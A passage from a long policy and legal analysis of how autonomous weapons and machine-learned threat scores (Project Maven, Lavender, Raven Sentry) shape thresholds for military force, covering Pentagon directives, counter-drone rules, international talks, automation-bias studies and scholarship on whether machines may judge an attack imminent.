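The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would put the review process into law. It would require systems to let operators take manual control and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision for anyone setting a threshold, because real attacks and accidental shootings are both too rare to provide much evidence on their own. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. The Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its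 operational testing office, which would check these weapons.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes defining the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapons, so this change could extend its tests to threat-scoring software far from any gun. A July 2026 article in Just Security proposes a smaller update that would also tighten the definition of an operator-supervised system. Both exemptions for automatic defence depend on that definition, which requires only that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not specify how many weapons one person may supervise or how many seconds that person must have to intervene.

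### Drones over American bases

The main exemption is meant for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. Most drones over bases in the United States do not fit that description. They are slow, many seem to be used only for surveillance, and some belong to hobbyists.

Inside the United States, a federal statute allows the defence secretary to authorise troops and staff with protective duties to disable or destroy a drone that threatens certain sites. The secretary defines what counts as a threat, in consultation with the transportation secretary. In June 2025 Trump signed an order that established further authorities and requirements for countering drones, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced guidance telling base commanders to judge a threat from all the circumstances.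 They no longer had to treat their authority as ending at the fence, and unauthorised surveillance of a protected site counted as a threat in itself.

This threshold is far lower than hostile intent, because a drone that is only filming can meet it without being about to attack. It is easier to justify at home than abroad. The drone has nobody aboard, the commander can often start with jamming, and shooting down a hobbyist's drone does not raise the question of when one state may attack another. The danger is mostly to other aircraft and people on the ground.

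At least one mistaken engagement is publicly known. In February 2026 the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to bring down a drone that had seemed threatening. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to members of Congress quoted by the Associated Press. As with the German frigate that fired at an American drone in the Red Sea, forces had failed to identify an aircraft from their own side. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows why failure to identify a drone is weak evidence of a threat when several agencies fly drones in the same area.

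In a later memorandum, dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth ordered faster safety reviews and faster approval of radio frequencies and software for counter-drone equipment, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A corrected copy dated 5 November required officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates drone defence, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

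Neither report describes a change in what counts as a threat or in who may order fire. But the reporting rule gives officials a reason to approve requests, since a refusal is recorded as a risk. Neither report mentions a matching "risk of action" entry for an approval that leads to a mistake. In the formula's terms, officials must record the harm from a missed attack but not the harm from a false alarm. The task force collects hazard assessments and approved safety measures, which should offset some of this. If they don't, the threshold could gradually fall without anyone rewriting it.

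Swarms fit the exemption better. Suppose sensors detect 20 drones 3 km away, flying at 40 metres per second. They will arrive in 75 seconds, and a crew that needs 10 seconds for each can deal with seven. Some defence against the other 13 would have to be automatic. But the exemption requires an attempted attack, and 20 drones that have come to film the base look much the same at 3 km. A person must judge the approach to be an attack, or a setting must classify it as one, before the system may fire automatically. On paper, jamming avoids this problem because the exemption that covers it requires neither an attack nor a supervisor. Whether that exemption also covers a laser that burns through a drone without hurting anyone is debatable.

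Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by October 2027. Its mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The mission does not cover when those forces may fire, but the command could still influence thresholds. Under the directive, the services design and test autonomous weapons, and the combatant commands use them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so its engineers might choose the default settings for weapons that commanders elsewhere would operate under their own rules of engagement.

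### Human control in Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and much of the argument has been about how to describe the human's part. The United States prefers "appropriate" human judgment, while France insists that a human stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Britain's defence ministry, quoted by The Cove, writes of control through "context-appropriate human involvement". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN's group of government experts has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "context" helps governments agree because it lets a navy argue that, during a missile attack, the appropriate human involvement is switching the gun on.

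The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, set out a stricter position in 2021. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target human beings. For all others, it recommends limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The same month, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. By China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US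 Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to a November Voice of America report, no written statement after the talks contained that agreement.

| Position | Different treatment for defensive systems? | Does it address the resort to force? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Yes, an exemption from senior review | No |
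| Red Cross, 2021 | No exemption, although many missile defences fit its limits | No |
| UN experts' draft, as of 2025 | No separate category | No, beyond general references to international law |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Left to the experts | Left to the experts, in a forum that deals with how wars are fought |
| American and Chinese statements, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, although "military decisions" could include it |

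The Red Cross has a good reason for not addressing when states may resort to force. It works with all sides in a war, which would be difficult if it also judged who had been right to start fighting. Its limits would still affect defensive systems. It accepts targets such as missiles, but it would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, and a Patriot battery under an airline route might not meet that condition.

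Bessent's wording is the only one in the table that could apply to a government deciding whether to strike first, but it is also the hardest to enforce. A general who accepts a machine's warning after ten seconds is "involved" in the decision, and without a written text the two governments can disagree about what they promised. Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons was narrower but written.

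### Rules of engagement for machines

Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes in his Lieber Institute article that armed forces regulate military AI through rules of engagement. Such rules already combine political, military and legal instructions, and lawyers can write them for a single mission and change them as events develop. He suggests that they could confine an AI system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, and specify whether an operator must direct it or only supervise it. They could also set time checks, require operators to report unexpected behaviour to a superior, and state when commanders need legal advice or must have an algorithm legally reviewed again because it has learned something new.

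The proposal would add limits on machines to the instructions commanders already receive about hostile intent. For example, a rule for a base might permit automatic fire only at uncrewed aircraft within 1 km, for no more than ten minutes at a time, and only while an officer watches the screen. Engineers could turn each condition into a setting, and investigators could later check whether the crew had obeyed it, neither of which is possible with a general requirement of appropriate judgment.

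Flexibility has disadvantages too. A commander with the right authority could change the distance from 1 km to 5 km overnight, and the public would probably not find out, because governments keep most rules of engagement secret. Someone also has to translate "hostile intent" into speeds, headings and signals before a machine can apply it. Vestner's approach would work best if the rules contained those values, so that a commander had to approve them knowingly. It could then complement the directive, whose tests apply before a weapon reaches the commander.

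### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the military can also restrict its use. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

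The limit on weapons was based on concerns about reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He did not distinguish between attack and defence. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon.

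According to The Washington Post, a Pentagon official asked during the negotiations whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and a defence official claimed Amodei had replied that they could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. If so, the two sides disagreed little about defensive uses, and the dispute was over whether a supplier could forbid lawful uses. The hypothetical still shows why the Pentagon objected to case-by-case permission, since a defence with 40 seconds to judge a track has no time for a phone call.

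Trump's June memorandum addressed the same worry by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system its forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a provision that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. The ban on remote shutdown is reasonable for a missile defence, because a shutdown could make it fail during an attack. But it also means that a supplier that found its model mistaking airliners for missiles could not switch the model off, though it could warn the Pentagon.

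Under the agreement OpenAI announced in February 2026, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This ties the limit largely to Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment but not human control of each shot. OpenAI said the agreement referred to laws and policies as they stood when it was made, so a later loosening of the directive would not loosen the limit. However, the 2023 version of the directive already permits operator-supervised missile defences to fire automatically.

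## From 2017: machine-learned threat scores and shifting thresholds

The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons do not cover software that only ranks people, vehicles or tracks for a human to consider, because such software is not a weapon. Armed forces increasingly build it with machine learning, which derives the criteria from examples instead of having people write them. The software scores how likely something is to be hostile. Whoever decides how high the score must be before anyone acts is setting a threshold for force, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

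The best-known American programme of this kind is Project Maven. The deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, set up its team in a memorandum of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, to bring machine learning into operations much faster. According to the Department of Defense, analysts could not keep up with millions of hours of video, and the team began with software to recognise 38 classes of object, mainly for the war against Islamic State.

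Recognising a lorry in a video is much simpler than judging whether it carries attackers, but Maven has since grown into a general system for analysing military data. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A single system is easier to use, but analysts with separate systems could notice when two of them disagreed, which is how warning crews identified the false alarms of 1980.

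It is unclear whether Maven has made strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of its early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced the software and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The rise could have other causes, since the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes there in March 2017 and strikes became more frequent.

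### From examples to a score

An Aegis rule is a statement an officer can read, such as one that alerts the operator if a boat will pass within two miles. A learned score leads to an alert or a shot through a different sequence of steps.

1. Labels: people go through past cases and mark which were hostile.
2. Features: developers choose what the program can take into account, such as speed, heading or radio silence.
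3. Training: the program adjusts the weight of each feature until its scores separate the labelled cases as well as possible.
4. Score: the trained model rates new cases.
5. Cut-off: somebody decides which scores lead to a response.
6. Action: an operator gets an alert, a patrol goes to look, or a weapon fires.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total, t, into a probability:

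score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose training on past encounters with boats produced a starting value of −5, plus 2 if a boat heads for the ship and 3 if it ignores the radio. A boat that does neither scores 0.7%. One that only heads for the ship scores 5%, one that only ignores the radio scores 12%, and one that does both scores 50%. With a cut-off of 40%, only the boat that does both sets off an alarm.

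The greater weight given to silence than to heading came from the training cases, without anyone choosing it. Silence may have been the stronger sign of hostility in those cases because they came from waters where innocent crews usually answer. Large modern models have millions or billions of weights, so an officer cannot check them as he could check an Aegis rule. The labels may also be doubtful, since an analyst has to guess whether to mark a boat as hostile if it turned away before anyone learned what its crew intended.

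### Choosing the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off reduces missed attacks and adds false alarms. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 boats are hostile.

| Cut-off | Hostile boats flagged | Hostile boats missed | Harmless boats flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 70 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 50 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches six more attackers and adds 44 false alarms, about seven for each additional attacker. Lowering it again to 50 catches three more and adds 147 false alarms, or 49 for each. If a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, lowering the threshold to 70 is worthwhile, but lowering it further to 50 is not. A score of 70 need not mean a 70% probability of attack, since most of the boats in the table that score above 70 are harmless.

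Engineers can measure these numbers, but choosing a row means deciding how many mistaken strikes are worth accepting to stop one attack. A commander or a minister should make that decision, but a developer may make it instead by shipping the software with a default threshold.

### Forecasting attacks

Some tools score places and dates instead of people or boats. Raven Sentry, the American software for predicting Taliban attacks, searched for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks, using sources such as weather data, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Thomas Spahr, an American colonel, wrote in a 2024 account that by October 2020, an attack followed about 70% of the time when the model gave its highest probabilities, of 80 to 90%. He considered the model about as accurate as human analysts, but much faster.

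These figures suggest that the model was somewhat overconfident, because events with an 80 to 90% probability should happen 80 to 90% of the time. They do not show how many attacks came without a warning. A correct warning can also be recorded as a false alarm if it brings extra guards and the Taliban call off their attack. A model retrained on those records will learn to ignore a real sign of an attack.

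Raven Sentry had plenty of examples to learn from because the Taliban attacked often, but invasions are much rarer. Erskine and Miller mention reported tests of attack prediction by Rhombus Power, a consultancy. The company has said it gave Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an 80% probability four months in advance, but one correct forecast is not enough to tell a very good model from one that predicts too many wars.

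The right cut-off also depends on how people respond to the warning. If a governor posts more guards, the forecast can be wrong fairly often without much harm. Using the same forecast to justify a strike on the suspected attackers would require a much higher cut-off.

### Conditions that differ from the training data

A threshold can become more or less reliable even if nobody changes it. Suppose a detector flags 95% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. During a war, 100 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile. The detector flags 95 of those and 9 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms are right. After a ceasefire, only one track in 1,000 is hostile. The detector now gives about ten false alarms for each real one, so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

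The detector is as accurate as before, but attacks are rarer, so a commander who fires at every alarm now acts on a 9% probability of attack instead of 91%. To restore 91%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. The drop follows from arithmetic, so the same problem affects any detector whose users do not account for how common attacks are.

The features used to score people can also change their meaning. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It also cites a 2021 book in which the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 explains how to build a similar "target machine". He lists changing phones every few months and moving house often among the signs that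 could raise a person's rating.

Those signs are less informative in war than they might be in peacetime. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. A model that had learned these signs before the war would have rated many more civilians as suspicious once it began. Outsiders can only infer whether this happened, because they do not know which features Lavender used or whether engineers retrained it.

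Firmer evidence comes from medicine, where outsiders can test such scores. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used score for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. The score missed two-thirds of the cases while triggering alarms for 18% of all patients, and it performed substantially worse than its developer had reported.

### A cut-off lowered under pressure

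The Lavender reporting also describes people moving a cut-off. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said his team ranked the results and set the threshold. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, the military approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the system had identified 90% of them correctly.

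Commanders then kept demanding more targets. A senior officer identified as B. told the magazine that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, which at times included police officers and civil defence workers.

Lowering the cut-off makes the 90% figure out of date. Suppose 90% of the names on a list of 20,000 are correct, and a lower cut-off adds 10,000 names, of which only 60% are correct. The list now contains 6,000 errors instead of 2,000, and the error rate has risen from 10% to 20%. Only a sample taken at the new cut-off would reveal this.

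Israel's military, the IDF, rejected these claims in a reply to the Guardian. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

The denial that any predictive system existed seems to contradict what an Israeli officer said before the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation by the officer, the AI chief, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool learned from data on known militants and a much larger group of unlabeled people, then searched for people who resembled the militants. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

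The claim that officers lowered the cut-off is less certain because it rests on anonymous testimony. Human Rights Watch could not establish how widely the military used its digital tools or what other intelligence it combined them with. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The Washington Post (republished by the NZ Herald) interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's AI systems, and one outside expert it quoted thought that Israel had lowered a different threshold, the one for acceptable civilian casualty rates.

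Israel used Lavender to choose whom to strike in a war already under way, not to forecast attacks. Under the laws of war, that choice depends on whether a person belongs to an armed group or takes part in the fighting. But commanders could press in the same way to change the cut-off on any adjustable score, and they might press harder when they fear a surprise attack.

### Operators who stop checking

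B. said that officers at first checked whether Lavender had confused one person with another. Once they decided it was usually right, they confirmed only that the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds. This check could catch a mistake if a woman was using the phone, but not if a militant had given his phone to his son.

In theory, AI could improve such checks. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will take over technical work and leave people more time for questions such as whether a strike is legal. If B.'s account is accurate, the military used the time saved to approve more targets.

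Experiments can measure this deference more precisely. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested or still in training, and the recommendation was right or wrong at random.

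Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 19% among people with the least familiarity with AI, 29% at middling levels and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it. With AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

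The 23% figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it does not measure automation bias directly. Participants got on average only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The 23% is also a share of all rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed with them. If half the advice was wrong, the two disagreed in about half of the rounds, and participants may have changed their answer in nearly half of those. Participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people defer than of how often a trained officer would.

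Colin Holbrook and colleagues found more deference in a 2024 experiment. Participants in a simulated drone mission identified targets as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and they became substantially less accurate.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied real failures, including Army and Navy air-defence incidents. They concluded that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, but that organisations can reduce it through training, design and procedures. Laboratory results and the Patriot accidents both provide evidence that the bias exists. There is weaker evidence that people check a machine-learned threat score less as they get used to it, and it comes mainly from the Lavender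 testimony.

Drift can also go the other way, with crews learning to ignore alarms, as Harold Brown feared after the false alarms of 1980. This may happen if more than nine alarms in ten are false, as in the ceasefire example.

### Practice that becomes a norm

What operators do may, over years, change what governments consider acceptable. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) argue that the repeated use of a weapon can create norms (standards of appropriateness) without a treaty or formal debate. For example, they argue that access to armed drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, and that governments now agree less about legal standards such as imminence than they did a decade earlier.

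The drone example only partly supports them. American officials defended their wider reading of imminence in speeches and legal papers, which means much of the change was deliberate and fairly public. The effect of drones is also hard to separate from that of al-Qaeda's attacks.

Air defence fits the theory better. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems and their accidents, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found that decades of added automation had reduced operators' role and often left them without the time, information or understanding of the system to question its output. Few people outside the armed forces debated this, because the systems seemed normal and defensive. Bode and Watts argue that this practice has set a low standard for what counts as human control.

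The accidents are good evidence that operators' role shrank. The claim that this lowered the standard for other weapons is an inference. The reverse can also happen, as it did when the US Army retrained Patriot crews after 2003. Learned threat scores are too new to show either pattern clearly.

### Legal choices made before a war

The legal scholar Asaf Lubin argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) that designers settle legal questions long before anyone uses a system in combat. International law regulates preparation for war only weakly. In peacetime, engineers make thousands of choices that build legal interpretations and value judgements into software. These choices later shape what operators see and do, but the engineers are far from the result and may escape responsibility.

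In a possible example from the Lavender reporting, a source who had worked with the data team said that the system's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, whoever assembled the data took a position on the legal question of who counts as a member of an armed group, and the model then applied that position to the whole population.

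Lubin's argument is stronger for labels than for cut-offs, because an officer using the system cannot easily see or change the labels, whereas B. described people changing the cut-off from day to day. Building a legal judgement into software may also have an advantage, because lawyers can examine and dispute a written number more easily than an officer's impression. Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization*, argues that AI will make some open-ended parts of targeting law more objective.

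Existing law places few requirements on designers. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are legal. The United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. It is unclear whether software that only scores people counts as a method of warfare. Lubin adds that 174 states have ratified the protocol but only a handful have publicly acknowledged conducting reviews. He wants international law to cover preparation for war and suggests either new treaties or wider readings of existing duties, without choosing between them.

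### Logging, recalibration and new reviews

A useful log would record each score, the model version, the cut-off in use, who had changed it and how long the operator spent on the decision. Commanders could then see within days that a cut-off was falling or that checks were getting shorter. Analysts would also need to examine a random sample of unflagged cases, because a log of alarms would not include missed attacks. Trainers could insert false alarms to test whether operators are still checking, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans.

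Recalibration means adjusting scores to match how often attacks happen. In the ceasefire example, the odds that any given track is hostile fall from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111. Dividing the odds behind each alarm by 111 turns 91% into about 8%, which the display could then show operators. This calculation is easy, but the new rate of attacks is hard to know, especially at the start of a crisis. If officials assume that an attack has become likely, recalibration will raise every score to reflect that assumption.

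Reviewers could also retest threat-scoring software after each update, much as Directive 3000.09 already requires for some autonomous weapons. Developers who update a model every few weeks would need a quick standard test, with a full review only if the results changed noticeably. But retesting after updates would miss the drop from 91% to 9% correct alarms, because a ceasefire does not change the software. Reviewers would also have to set an error rate, measured in use, above which operators must stop relying on the score until someone retests it.

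## From 2019: whether a machine may judge an attack imminent

Even with a threat score, a person still has to decide whether an attack is close enough to justify firing. Engineers could give that decision to the machine too, but the machine would then need some version of the rules of engagement and the law behind them. Roboticists started working on the rules about ten years before lawyers seriously discussed whether a state may let a machine judge that an attack is imminent.

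### Rules of engagement as code

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, published the best-known design in 2009. His "ethical governor" is a program that checks each shot a robot plans before the weapon can fire. It applies prohibitions from the laws of war, which might include a ban on firing near a hospital, and obligations from the mission's orders, which might include engaging enemy tanks in a certain valley. The robot may fire only if the shot breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so it holds fire in any situation the orders do not cover. Arkin also argued that a robot can wait longer than a soldier when it is unsure, because it has no life of its own to protect.

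In 2022 the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School took a more modest approach, using mission rules in a format that both commanders and an uncrewed vehicle's software can read. Commanders can then see which limits they are approving, and software can check the orders for gaps before the vehicle leaves.

Schieman, a critic of such schemes, objects that following an abstract rule takes context and global reasoning, meaning an understanding of the whole situation. For example, a programmer could easily write a rule that lets a ship fire at a boat that ignores warnings and keeps approaching. But an officer on the bridge may know that there is a regatta that day, or that someone has been jamming the radio channel since morning. Either fact could change the right decision, and no programmer could list all such facts in advance.

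Newer AI has weakened this objection. A large language model can take account of the regatta and the jammed channel, and apply a rule written in ordinary English. But nobody can read the model as an officer could read Arkin's two lists. Engineers can only test its judgement, so they have to choose between relying on it and using rules they can inspect.

### Necessity and proportionality

*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018), published in a law journal in 2019, opened the legal debate. Deeks, Lubell and Murray saw advantages in programs that predict likely outcomes, compare the risks of different choices and find patterns that analysts would miss. But they doubted that programmers could turn "contested and malleable concepts" (quoted in Roscini) into yes-or-no decisions. They also noted that states have launched relatively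 few armed attacks since 1945, in circumstances so varied that a program may learn little from one attack about the next.

Even when an attack is under way, force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Roscini doubts that software can judge either condition. Necessity means that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. A state need not try the alternatives first, but it must have good reason to expect them to fail. Software would have to estimate what would happen if diplomats intervened, then decide whether it is reasonable to rely on that outcome.

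Proportionality has two readings. The first compares the size of the response with the size of the attack, and it is much easier to code because a program can count ships and casualties. The judges in *Oil Platforms* did something like this when they found the American operation of 1988 too large. But Roscini and most other scholars reject this reading and compare the response with its purpose, which is to stop the attack, because a state might otherwise lose the only effective defence it has. For preemptive force, a program would also have to guess the size of an attack that has not happened.

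How much these difficulties matter depends on the stage of the attack. When a missile is seconds from a ship, there is no peaceful alternative to shooting it down, and doing so will seldom be excessive. A close-in gun can therefore meet both conditions without software to assess them. A machine that fires at approaching aircraft has to rule out many more possibilities, and one that strikes launchers on the ground would need most of the judgement a cabinet would need to make the same decision.

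Roscini adds that a state should normally demand that the attacker stop, unless this is clearly futile, and must suspend its self-defence once the Security Council has taken effective measures. A person therefore has to be able to interrupt the machine. He is more positive about using AI to advise governments, by forecasting damage or simulating whether sanctions would work. Having such tools may even raise the legal standard a government must meet, because it is judged on the information reasonably available to it. But he thinks a system that reports a 90% likelihood of attack would also have to give the grounds, so that a minister could check them.

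### Striking on a forecast

Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, propose changing the law to reflect better prediction. Under their revised test of necessity, embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine, could authorise force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They reason that if a system has analysed every move and correctly predicted every outcome, striking early is for the greater good. Roscini describes a head of state whose psychology, record and weapons lead an AI system to predict that he will sooner or later attack a neighbour. On this view, the neighbour might lawfully remove him first.

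This argument would be hard to answer if the attack were certain and nothing else could prevent it, since waiting would only cause more deaths. Roscini replies that the argument mistakes probability for certainty. Unlike chess, a crisis between states is not confined to two players and a limited set of moves.

These forecasts are also hard to test. To be 95% confident that they are wrong less than 1% of the time, a government would need about 300 forecasts of an attack that had all come true. Dan Reiter lists only 67 wars since 1816. The government would also have to refrain from acting on a forecast to find out whether it was right.

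The proposal also has a problem with necessity, the condition it is meant to revise. The further away an attack is, the more time there is to prevent it peacefully. A forecast would therefore have to show that the attack would come whatever diplomats did, which is much harder than showing that it is likely if nothing changes. Michael Schmitt's original last-window test required the attacker to be already irrevocably committed. Without that requirement, Grimal and Pollard's proposal would permit preventive force based on a calculation that nobody has been able to test.

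### Letting the machine take the first blow

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, and its crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, but Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent to firing one because he did not think they were under attack.

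Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, opens with this episode and considers what would happen if a computer made the decision. He accepts that a state may strike first when an attack meets the Caroline formula, and argues that autonomous weapons will push courts towards a purely objective test of whether it did. Under such a test, all that matters is whether the attack was really coming, not what the state believed. Investigators cannot usefully ask a neural network what it thought it saw, as they could a sailor. Leys expects fewer false claims of self-defence to succeed as a result, and expects states to build weapons that record more, since a state that claims self-defence has to prove it.

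The software's opacity is a weaker reason for an objective test than it seems, because investigators can still interview the people who chose the training data, ran the tests and switched the weapon on. They could ask whether those people acted reasonably without knowing what happened inside the machine.

Leys also proposes four rules for autonomous weapons in a crisis.

1. First blow: a swarm may not fire until an enemy weapon has actually struck, unless the attack threatens human life. If a missile radar locks on to drones patrolling a disputed border, they may dodge, but they may not shoot at the launcher until the missile has exploded.
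2. War-or-peace switch: a simple, robust radio link tells the weapon whether hostilities are still going on. A submarine drone could receive this by very low frequency radio even after its side had lost its satellites.
3. Auto-off: if the weapon hears nothing for a set time, such as 72 hours, it stops hunting and returns to a defensive setting.
4. Orange box: before it fires, the weapon sends the data behind its decision to a friendly system. The rule takes its name from the colour of aircraft flight recorders. A Harpy drone that dives into a radar otherwise destroys the evidence that could justify the strike.

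The first-blow rule follows Arkin's point that a robot can risk waiting. Comparing the two possible errors also supports the rule. In Leys's border example, waiting when the attack is real would lose 5 to 10% of the swarm to a missile, a small loss compared with killing the crew of a launcher that was never going to fire. American policy takes the opposite approach, since its exemption from senior review is looser for weapons that defend uncrewed craft.

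The rule's exception weakens it, because to know whether an attack threatens human life, the machine has to judge that an attack is coming, which is the judgement Leys wants to take away from it. The rule would not have restrained a machine in charge of B-59 either, because there were people aboard. "Auto-off" similarly leaves the weapon on, monitoring for threats that meet the Caroline formula. These rules are worthwhile because they would reduce how often a machine has to judge imminence, but they would not remove the need.

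### Whether the victim may shoot back

Leys thinks that if a machine mistakenly sinks a foreign warship and no human ordered the shot, the victim state may have no right to defend itself. Under *Nicaragua*, sending armed bands can be an armed attack but supplying weapons is not, and he argues that an autonomous weapon might be treated like supplied weapons rather than an armed band. He likes the practical result because the victim could demand compensation but would have no legal ground for firing back.

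Katie Johnston argues that AI does not change the threshold, in an article for International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). In her view, whether force amounts to an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, not on fault or intention, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine started it, or whether either was mistaken. If AI raises new problems about which acts belong to a state, she would leave them to the general rules on attribution.

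Johnston has the better argument, because the people who received the weapons in *Nicaragua* decided for themselves how to use them, whereas a state that launches its own armed drone has not given it to anyone else. Leys also relies on cases about naval mines, but *Oil Platforms* left that question open.

Her view need not lead to more wars. Force in self-defence must still be necessary, which is hard to argue when the other government has admitted a malfunction and switched the weapons off. A victim might not believe the admission, which is a good reason for something like Leys's orange box.

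### Force that nobody intended

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) examines whether a state can break the UN Charter's ban on force without intending to use force. Most writers on the law of force think it cannot. Buchan distinguishes three kinds of intent they might require.

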